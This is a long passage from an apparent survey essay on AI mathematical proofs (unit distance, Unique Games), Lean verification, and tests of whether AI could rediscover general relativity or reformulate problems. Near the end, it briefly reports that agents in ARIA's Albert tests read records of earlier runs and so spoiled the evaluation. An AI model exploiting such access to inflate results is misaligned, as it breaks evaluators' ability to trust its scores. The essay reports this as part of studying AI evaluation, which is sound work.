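The set has *n* points, where *n* is at most Aᶠ for a constant *A*. Even after the losses at the edges, each point has on average at least Bᶠ others one unit away, where *B* is a constant greater than 1. Since *B* equals Aᵋ for some fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + ε), up to a constant factor. Erdős had conjectured that such growth was impossible.

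The argument needs infinitely many fields whose lattices do not become too sparse as the degree rises. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to find them. They proved that a certain kind of group with *d* generators is infinite if it has at most d²/4 relations, and here an infinite group gives an infinite tower of fields. Alon and colleagues use a group with five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 6.25.

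### What people improved afterwards

The model's own proof used many different primes once each, which meant balancing how many it could use against how sparse the lattice became. Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that a single prime used many times was enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. These changes made the proof easier to follow, but the resulting exponent was only just above 1. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then sharpened every step. Others continued online, partly with ChatGPT's help, and the page *Erdős unit distance exponent* records their progress:

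| Source of the bound | Exponent of *n* |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | 1, in the limit |
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1.0358 |
| The most this method could give | 1.243 |
| Upper limit for any arrangement, known since 1984 | 1.333 |

With Sawin's exponent, doubling the number of points increases the number of pairs per point by about 1%, however many points there are.

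The idea also helped with another of Erdős's problems. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums but only 19 products. The sum-product conjecture says that in any large set, either the sums or the products must be nearly as numerous as the square of the set's size. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved this for real numbers with sets taken from number fields of large degree. They say the OpenAI result inspired them to try, but the proof is their own except for a short argument for one lemma, which GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. A few weeks later an AI agent also found disproofs, as reported in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026). The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

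Sawin tried to extend the method to unit distances in three dimensions and to the smallest number of different distances that *n* points can have, but found serious obstacles in both cases.

### A known representation in a new place

None of the main ingredients was new. Erdős's grid amounts to the simplest case of the construction, and number theorists had used lattices from Golod and Shafarevich's towers to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of factors. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, objects that the model's paper did not properly credit earlier work like this.

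The new step was to let the degree of the field grow with the number of points. Sawin explains that people would not have stumbled on it because repeating Erdős's argument in any single larger field gives the main part of his old bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field might help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a family of fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it often leads nowhere.

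Most people believed Erdős, so they had not been looking for a counterexample. Wood thinks the same experts would have found one if they had spent as much time searching as they spent studying the proof. But they had no reason to spend that time searching until the model's proof appeared. According to an abridged record of its reasoning, the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture. At one point it wrote that the algebraic numbers needed for such point sets might have enormous degree, that this could be an opportunity as well as a nuisance, and that "number fields deserve a closer look."

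Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how deep such a step is by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. Here the hints might be, in order, to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree with small primes. Gowers guesses that the list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled the related distinct distances problem.

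I would call this a significant reformulation but not a new representation.

The question stayed the same, but answering it now required knowledge of the sparseness of lattices rather than the spacing of points. Number theorists had built the necessary theory decades earlier, like the highway on the far bank in Waszek's comparison. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, similarly told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

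### The code in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in the autumn of 2026, is a better candidate for a new representation. It concerns rules that link pairs of unknowns. Suppose each unknown is a number from 0 to 4, with sums starting again from 0 after 4, and the rules are

x₂ = x₁ + 1, x₃ = x₂ + 1, x₃ = x₁ + 3

The game is "unique" because under each rule the value of one unknown determines the other. The first two rules imply x₃ = x₁ + 2, so at most two of the three can hold.

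If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because guessing one value fixes all those linked to it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to fail. Suppose either some choice satisfies 99% of the rules or no choice satisfies more than 1%. He conjectured that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard when each unknown has enough possible values. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, if he is right, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method on many optimisation problems.

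Proving this requires turning a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. A common strategy replaces each unknown with a long table that encodes its value, and adds rules that compare entries at slightly different positions. A table that encodes a value should satisfy nearly all the rules, while a table that encodes nothing should break most of them. These aims conflict because larger differences in position, which researchers call noise, cause both kinds of table to break more rules.

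Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes its central device, the "latent alphabet gadget". Positions in the table are strings of bits, and the possible values form a smaller space inside the space of positions. A decoder C reads a value from each position, and moving the position by a value *k* changes the answer by exactly *k*:

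C(x + k) = C(x) + k

The test adds a random string *a* and compares C(x + a) with C(x). The model found a decoder and a kind of noise for which

- the two answers rarely differ, so honest tables pass
- any family of linear functions that captures enough independent information about the value detects the noise at least one time in eight.

A linear decoder could not do this. It would satisfy C(x + a) = C(x) + C(a). Because it recovers the whole value, it would itself detect the noise at least one time in eight, so honest tables would fail too often. The model's decoder therefore contains products of variables. It starts from a block with the three products x₂x₃, x₁x₃ and x₁x₂, and the full construction combines such blocks recursively.

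Because of the second property, a table that often passes the test must have mostly simple structure, which a theorem already proved by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra can handle. In 2018 three other researchers had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose, but could not combine them with the rest of a proof. The model instead kept the simpler test and changed the noise.

It is unclear whether the proof needed such a strange code. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a code she considers natural. People were also making progress by other means. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and rushed to publish his own result. Three days later, he and two students released a 95-page proof of a weaker statement. Their proof relies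 on a new code that the students had devised.

### Checking proofs that nobody understands

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, including the Unique Games proof. A day later, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Moshkovitz, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what the gadget guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

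Mathematicians could trust the result anyway because it came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof has to spell out every definition and step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic, no matter how confusing the argument is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Unique Games proof fills 475 files and includes proofs of the older theorems it relies on, such as the one by Khot, Minzer and Safra.

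People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this can be much easier than reading the proof. Another result in the release is that however we colour the plane with five colours, some two points one unit apart share a colour. Its statement takes one line of Lean, while the proof runs to about 24,500 lines.

Many of the manuscripts in the rest of the release had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The day after publication, the company withdrew three papers and patched 14 because of a sign error, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof that depends on one.

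The unit distance proof earned trust the traditional way, by having experts read it. This worked because the proof was short. Wang remarks that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Wood worries that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Lean removes most of that danger, and researchers now use it routinely for AI-written mathematics. In November 2026, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presented a result that instances of an unreleased Anthropic model had found, along with a formal proof that Lean's kernel had accepted.

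Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions improve our understanding. No comparable checker exists for the concepts of AI alignment.

### Whether AI creates concepts or only solves problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results by Astra. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown cautioned that "Astra isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures," as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. In September, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

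The unit distance result fits this criticism fairly well. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, gave "a moderated yes" when he considered whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the subject. It showed that number theory is far more relevant to such questions than they had suspected. But it gave them no new geometric tools, which a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required.

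The October release is harder to dismiss. Xie examined 38 of its 372 groups of papers for devices that the proofs had introduced. Many were established methods in new settings, but Xie classed a good number as new, including the Unique Games gadget. Xie has already used one of the new devices, a lemma about simplifying logical circuits that the model had applied to circuits with three layers, to obtain a further theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers. These judgements are provisional, since AI systems did the initial reading and the search for earlier work was incomplete. Several devices closely resemble earlier ones that the papers did not cite.

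Still, Brown's remark concerned whole branches of mathematics, and the evidence on that point has not changed much. Xie found no new theory comparable in scope to motives or perfectoid spaces, which have guided large parts of modern geometry and number theory. A construction inside one proof is also much smaller in scope than Grothendieck's schemes, which gave other mathematicians a new language for their own problems.

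However, this is weak evidence about what AI can do. The release consists largely of answers to questions that people had already asked, so one would not expect it to contain a new branch of mathematics. The Unique Games proof arose as an intermediate goal while the model was working on a different question, so the model can at least choose some of its own problems along the way. It may also be too early to judge. Étale cohomology took about six years to go from an idea to a working theory, and mathematicians have had the October papers for two months. Gowers wrote in May that he expected AI to become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions soon.

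The medallists' point about understanding applies however inventive the models are. A concept that exists only in an unreadable proof is of little use to anyone else, even if the proof is correct. Moshkovitz, despite her complaints, wrote that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Some mathematicians have begun to do that learning with other results. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, takes a problem that was solved in "a flurry of AI developments" and spends 26 pages explaining how a person might have thought of each step.

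## Curved spacetime as a test of machine discovery

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, describes gravity as a curvature of space and time instead of a force. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed using it to test AI, as 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. He suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at the theory. This would differ from the AI proofs of 2026, which mostly answered questions that people had already posed, because hardly anyone in 1911 was looking for a geometry of gravity.

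### How gravity became geometry

Einstein's special relativity of 1905 concerns observers who move at constant speed relative to one another. They disagree about distances and times. If one of them says that an event happened at place *x* and time *t*, another who moves at speed *v* gives its time as

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski, who had taught Einstein mathematics in Zurich, pointed out that all the observers agree about one combination, c²t² − x². He treated it as a kind of squared distance in a single four-dimensional spacetime.

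Suppose that a spaceship takes 5 years to travel 3 light years, as measured on Earth. Its speed is 0.6 times the speed of light, so the trip lasts (5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 4 years on board. For the passengers, the ship has not moved, so the time squared minus the distance squared is 4² − 0² = 16. On Earth it is 5² − 3², also 16.

Minkowski's version of special relativity contains the same information as Einstein's and makes no new predictions. Einstein reportedly dismissed it as "superfluous learnedness", but he changed his mind within a few years and later wrote that general relativity might never have developed beyond its infancy without it.

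Einstein changed his mind because of gravity. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any weight. Conversely, if a closed box accelerates through empty space, objects released inside it reach the floor together whatever they are made of, just as they would on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, which is called the equivalence principle. If all bodies fall in the same way, their paths can be a property of spacetime rather than of the bodies.

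Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two points on a flat map, but the formula needs adjusting on a globe because a degree of longitude covers less ground near the poles. Physicists can adjust Minkowski's formula similarly, using ten coefficients whose values vary from point to point, which they call the metric. Newton's theory described gravity with a single number at each point, and Einstein replaced that number with these ten.

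In curved spacetime, a falling body follows the straightest available path. Over short distances, this is the path on which a clock carried by the body would record the most time. On a ball thrown upwards, such a clock would run faster the higher it is and slower the faster it moves. The ball's arc balances these two effects so that the clock records the most time overall.

### A right answer that failed a wrong test

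Einstein still needed an equation to connect the metric with the matter and energy that cause gravity. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retells what followed, relying on the historian John Norton. Einstein wanted the theory to apply to accelerated observers and to count gravity's own energy as a source of gravity. The theory also had to agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging and bodies move slowly.

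Grossmann found the Riemann tensor, an array of numbers that shows how spacetime is curved, whichever coordinates one uses. Adding up some of its entries gives ten numbers, Rᵢₖ, which suggests the equation

Rᵢₖ = −κTᵢₖ

Here Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and κ sets the strength of gravity. The final equation of 1915 is

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

where gᵢₖ is the metric and R is a single number calculated from it and Rᵢₖ. In empty space both equations reduce to Rᵢₖ = 0, so the simpler one would already have given the right orbits for the planets.

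Einstein and Grossmann rejected the field equation Rᵢₖ = 0 because they thought it did not agree with Newton's law. In Einstein's earlier theory of unchanging fields, gravity affected only the coefficient that governs clocks, and space stayed flat. If space is flat and gravity is weak, Rᵢₖ = 0 allows only a uniform field, not one that weakens with distance as the Sun's does. But weak gravity also curves space slightly. This curvature barely affects slow bodies, so Newton had not needed it. It does affect light, which is why in the final theory the Sun bends passing starlight twice as much as Einstein had predicted in 1911.

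In 1913 they published a different theory, which Einstein had pieced together from conservation laws and his earlier work. Its equations were complicated and had no clear geometrical meaning. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that the theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. He also knew that his argument ruling out any other theory was flawed. He went back to curvature and submitted four papers in four weeks. The third gave Mercury's orbit correctly, and the fourth contained the final equation.

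The successful representations differed from Zeeman's social models mainly in agreeing with known results. Here the same check led two very capable people to reject a nearly correct equation, which delayed them by more than two years. Newton's law was a good check, and the final theory passes it, but they were wrong about what the law looks like when written in terms of the metric. Comparing a new representation with an old result requires translating one into the other, so a mismatch may come from the translation. Einstein returned to the rejected equation only after its replacement had failed several other tests.

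Geometry may not have been the only way to reach Einstein's field equations. Feynman later reached them from special relativity and quantum field theory by treating gravity as an effect of gravitons. But he knew which equations he was looking for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, credit the Feynman example to Zheng-Xin, who used it in a reply to Zahavy.

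### Whether language models can form new premises

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not have taken Einstein's step. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule, induction is finding a rule in many examples, and abduction is guessing at something new that would explain a surprising fact. He thinks that AI is good at induction and getting good at deduction, but that general relativity required abduction.

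He rules out induction because there were hardly any data to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that improves theories by reducing their errors would have had almost no error to work on. Even a program searching for the simplest theory might have chosen an extra planet over curved spacetime, because curved spacetime makes the mathematics harder at first and simplifies things only later.

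This seems right about the measurements, but physicists did have a contradiction to work on. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity does not allow. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find contradictions between theories by searching the literature, much as it finds bugs in code.

Zahavy rules out deduction because it needs premises, which Einstein lacked. Deduction does need some set of premises, but Feynman's route shows that different ones can lead to the same theory. Zahavy also concedes that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest, and might catch the mistake about unchanging fields. That seems right, given this year's AI proofs.

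The last part of the argument is the weakest. Zahavy holds that Einstein made his guess by imagining what it feels like to fall or to stand in an accelerating box. Because language models have only text and no sensations, he calls them "structurally incapable" of such a guess. But Balani and Panda point out that other great guesses did not depend on sensation. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges radiation of frequency ν only in portions of energy hν, where h is a constant. He arrived at this by calculation, using a method of counting arrangements that he borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann.

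Balani and Panda say Planck was reacting to a classical prediction of infinite energy. Historians generally think this prediction had little influence on him, and that he was trying to justify a formula he had already fitted to new measurements. The example still counts against Zahavy, since neither account involves bodily experience. Balani and Panda also mention a reply by Farmer, who thinks some abduction is recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. A diagram can be enough to prompt that recognition, and the equivalence principle may be an example.

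Balani and Panda theorize that a machine will give up a rule only after its errors have had physical consequences for it. They cite a finding that a model's outputs stayed about equally varied as tasks got harder and its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests that the model did not detect how badly it was doing. That is a weakness, but it does not show that the model cannot form a new hypothesis.

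Some experimental evidence supports Zahavy. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. 张 reports that the model came up with different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. The result shows that a system can learn from data without finding the theory behind them, but the model was specialised for orbits, so it doesn't show what a general language model can do when asked for a theory.

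Mullainathan rates the unit distance disproof more highly, as real conceptual progress. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions, although it was still combining ideas from the literature. The strange code in the Unique Games proof went further. Both results count against the idea that a system trained on text can only repeat it. They do not refute Zahavy directly, because he limits his argument to physics and allows that mathematics may need a different kind of simulation. But he has shown only that Einstein used his imagination in a certain way, which does not rule out other ways.

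His remedy is to connect language models to simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes letting a model call up a simulation partway through its reasoning. This might help, but an ordinary simulation of a falling lift shows only what Newton would have expected, and Einstein's achievement was to see that this behaviour mattered.

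In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) also see a gap, but they do not think it is permanent. They sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has produced many discoveries in the first group, such as predictions of protein shapes, and some in the second, including formulas for particle scattering. They put general relativity in the third group and know of no AI discoveries there.

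Shalyt and colleagues attribute the empty third group to a lack of judgement rather than a lack of creativity. They write that new ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which one will be worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn from. Training also rewards answers that most experts would accept, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. This explanation is plausible, but the empty third group is weak evidence for any permanent limit, because very few physicists have made such a discovery either and capable language models have existed for only a few years.

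### Models that know only old texts

David Benrimoh and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an AI can rediscover a historical breakthrough, an idea first set out in *The Einstein Test* (2025). In their more detailed version, published in May 2026, a committee secretly chooses a breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The AI may learn only from this material. It is told which problems puzzled scientists at the time, and can ask a team of experts for the result of any experiment that would have been possible then. It passes if it produces a theory equivalent to the historical one or better. The proposal leaves open how much time the AI should get and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

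Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the best-known attempt at something like this. He trained a language model with about 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on texts from before 1900. He then described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. In one case it answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. According to 张, the model usually failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

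Hla's prompts also gave the model a lot of help. By choosing the photoelectric effect, he had already told it which of thousands of known facts was important. For general relativity he supplied the thought experiment about the lift, which in Zahavy's account is the step that a machine cannot take. Success there would have shown that the model could draw the right conclusion from Einstein's thought experiment, but not that it could have come up with the experiment. Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the description of the problem must not contain a "guiding hand".

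The failures are not very informative either, because the model is so small. A later version, *GPT-1905*, has the same design with a cutoff of 1905. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens (pieces of words) from old books and newspapers. The training texts include Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity.

Larger historical models are possible, but the supply of text limits them. In April 2026 Nick Levine and colleagues released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on texts from before 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our* reports their estimate that there may be more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Nobody would expect a model at GPT-3.5's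 level to produce the AI proofs of 2026, so its failure to find general relativity would be weak evidence about today's models.

Collecting more old text also makes it harder to keep out new knowledge. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a modern edition may add an introduction or notes. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, one of talkie's outputs gave Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency as 1933 to 1937. He served until 1945, but nobody in 1930 could have known even the first date. 张 adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. A few stray sentences about curved spacetime could similarly spoil a test of whether a model can discover general relativity.

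### Disguised and recent discoveries

Testing a modern model while hiding which discovery the question is about would be much easier, but risky. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why. A language model with 20 billion parameters was given three historical pairs of theories and two invented ones, and had to say which theory in each pair reinterpreted the facts instead of patching the old picture. One pair was relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. With the real names, the model chose correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name and symbol with a neutral one, it was correct 48% of the time, about what guessing would give.

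Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even in disguise, because √(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever *v* is called. Disguised tests therefore work worst with the most famous discoveries.

Using discoveries made after a model's training avoids this problem. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems drawn from 1,214 recent machine learning papers. A language model turned each paper's summary into a problem without its solution, and other models tried to solve it. These were ordinary conference papers, although Mishra and colleagues had originally described the project as recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms. The models solved more than 70% of the problems but matched the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models solved the problems rather than remembering the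 answers.

Lenient grading could explain part of the difference. The judge was a language model that had also written some of the solutions, and it counted a proposal as a success if it looked feasible and complete. In a separate blind comparison, 20 researchers thought the AI's proposal solved the problem better than the published one in 73.5% of cases, excluding ties. This makes the high success rate more credible, but the researchers, like the model, were judging descriptions rather than working systems. The models did worst where a solution depended on an analogy with another field, as many changes of representation do.

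### Worlds with invented laws

Another way to prevent a model from remembering the answer is to invent the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described three worlds in everyday language. In one, force determines a body's speed rather than its acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when they let go. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the third, every measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a cup, shrinks by 1% a second.

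Each model read 10 to 12 observations and proposed rules to explain them. It then made the rules precise, used them to predict new situations, and reviewed its own work. Every stage took place in a new session, with only the earlier answers to go on. Words such as "acceleration" and "energy" were forbidden where they would bring in ordinary physics. Each model had five attempts at each world and passed only if it got through all the stages before the review, with well-organised rules in the first two worlds:

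| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes determine speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Everything shrinks | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Gemini's errors usually came from falling back on real physics. In the first world, it mostly explained the observations with the ordinary law of acceleration. In the shrinking world, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, often because the calculations started from the assumption that energy was shrinking. For example, a weight on a spring that swings 10 cm should swing only 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If its energy shrinks by 1% a second instead, the swing shrinks by only about half a percent a second and is still 6 cm.

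In the reviews, the models missed their own errors in at least two thirds of the attempts that contained one. This weakens the hope that a model can check its own reframings.

Zhang's grading is strict, however. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions all five times, but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Without that requirement, the three models together would have passed 9 of 15 attempts instead of 6. In Aristotle's world, Claude lost marks for predicting how a feather falls in a vacuum, because Aristotle thought a vacuum was impossible, although this was not one of the eight rules that the models had to discover.

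*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert that runs its own experiments in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws and three to six instruments. One copy of a language model suggests hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. They can work for up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship in a world about causes and effects. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in the physics, ecology or genetics worlds. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

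ARIA's grading is much more generous than Zhang's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. ARIA does not penalise wrong laws, so a model could submit many guesses and lose nothing. It counts only the best of three runs, so a model that finds all the laws in one run out of five will get a complete result about half the time. ARIA also reports that agents sometimes read the records of earlier runs when they had access to them. This is sensible for a scientist but ruins the test, so ARIA now isolates the runs from one another.

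Shalyt and colleagues want more tests of both kinds, with invented laws and with historical discoveries. They suggest that if AI passes them but still finds no comparable theory of the real world, the reason may be that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test, rather than a shortcoming of AI. But passing a test like Zhang's would not show that a machine could have found general relativity, because his hidden laws can be stated in everyday words. Einstein could not write down his law until he had replaced Newton's single number with the metric.

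## Experiments in which machines restate or reframe problems

Computer scientists have wanted machines to choose their own representations since the 1960s. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel (1968) reformulated a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries they are with. He changed the formulation five times, each time making the puzzle easier for a program to solve. For example, tracking the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank, instead of each person's location, cuts the possible arrangements of people and boat from 128 to 32. Amarel made the changes himself and discussed how a machine might make them.

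*Automating representation change across domains for reasoning* (Stockdill, 2022) describes a system from Cambridge that recommends a representation for a given problem, such as a triangle of dots instead of algebra for adding the numbers from 1 to *n*. People first have to describe each representation and list the correspondences between them, for instance that stacking rows of dots is like adding, so the system chooses among representations that people already know.

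Language models can write new versions of a problem, but to be useful they must also choose the right one and leave the problem alone when it doesn't need reformulating. Experiments suggest that they are much better at producing reformulations than at judging them.

### Rewriting problems that have an answer key

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, measured how much the wording of a problem matters to eight language models. They took 2,128 problems in mathematics, logic and programming from standard benchmarks, analysed half of them and held back the other 1,064 for a later test. A language model rewrote the problems without seeing the answers, in three ways:

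- decomposition spells out the intermediate goals but does not solve them
- typed reformulation recasts the task as a different kind of task, such as checking a claim or making a plan
- concept reduction removes the story and states the quantities and relations, sometimes in symbols.

Every rewrite had to keep the facts, the constraints and the correct answer, so the versions should contain the same information. Any difference in accuracy should then come from how easily a model can use each version. Two people checked 240 rewrites and agreed in 95% of cases on whether the task had stayed the same.

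In one programming problem, GPT-4o-mini had to add a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. It changed the existing list and failed the test. When the problem was rewritten as a question about what the list should look like after the addition, the model returned a new list and passed. Some of the gain in cases like this may come from clearing up an ambiguity rather than from making the reasoning easier.

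With the original wording, the models solved 56.0% of the analysed problems on average. Counting a problem as solved if the original or any rewrite led to the right answer raises the figure to 83.6%. This higher figure is only a ceiling, because picking the version that worked requires the answer key. The count also allows each model several attempts at a problem instead of one. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, but at least one of six independent guesses is right 82% of the time.

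To see how much the extra attempts mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini more attempts without the special rewrites:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording, once | 43.7% |
| Original wording, three times | 50.3% |
| Original wording, six times | 54.8% |
| Original wording and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original wording and a fixed set of the three kinds of rewrite | 76.0% |

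Trying the original problem six times produces about a third of the gain from 43.7% to 76.0%, and free paraphrasing produces about half. The rest seems to depend on the kind of rewrite. But GPT-4o-mini was one of the two weakest models in the study and had more to gain than most, so the proportions may differ for stronger models.

Decomposition allows a fairer estimate because each problem had only one such rewrite, so nobody could pick the best of several. These rewrites raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. The published figures imply that, out of every 100 problems, about 12 answers changed from wrong to right and about 8 from right to wrong. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate model on the original wording, fell from 63.6% to 60.9%.

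### Choosing a rewrite or keeping the original

Which rewrite helps depends on the type of problem. On problems that ask for a choice among categories, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6 points. In one case, typed reformulation turned a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work into an evaluation of policy, and GPT-4o-mini no longer answered it correctly.

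Zhang and colleagues then used the held-back problems to test whether a model could choose without the answer key. GPT-4o decided which problems to rewrite and how, first on its own judgement and then with a guide. The guide listed which kind of rewrite had worked best for each type of problem in the first half of the data, and GPT-4o was to keep the original when in doubt. For comparison, a random draw chose the same mix of rewrites about as often as the guided model did. The eight models then solved the resulting versions:

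| Who chose | Problems rewritten | Change in accuracy on those problems | Accuracy on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, original wording throughout | 0% | | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o on its own judgement | 19.5% | −5.6 points | 60.0% |
| Random draw | 18.1% | +0.8 points | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o with the guide | 18.7% | +11.0 points | 63.8% |

GPT-4o left about four fifths of the problems alone with or without the guide, but it was worse at choosing which ones to leave when it didn't have the guide. Of the problems the models had originally solved, they got 13.0% wrong when GPT-4o chose without the guide and 1.3% wrong when it chose with the guide.

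The comparison with the random draw is the most informative because the random and guided rewrites passed the same quality filter. The difference of about ten points therefore comes from matching the rewrite to the problem. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a filter for GPT-4o's unguided choices, so some of the loss there may come from bad rewrites that a filter would have caught.

The benefit over the whole set was only about two points, because the guided model rewrote fewer than a fifth of the problems. Even that figure is uncertain, because accuracy seems to have varied from run to run for reasons unrelated to the rewriting. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.0 point on the problems that GPT-4o rewrote without the guide but 6.7 points overall, although the other problems should have been unchanged. The held-back problems came from the same eight benchmarks as the others, so nobody knows whether the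 guide would work in a new field. Making a guide for a new field would require many problems with known answers.

### Letting a solver measure the gain

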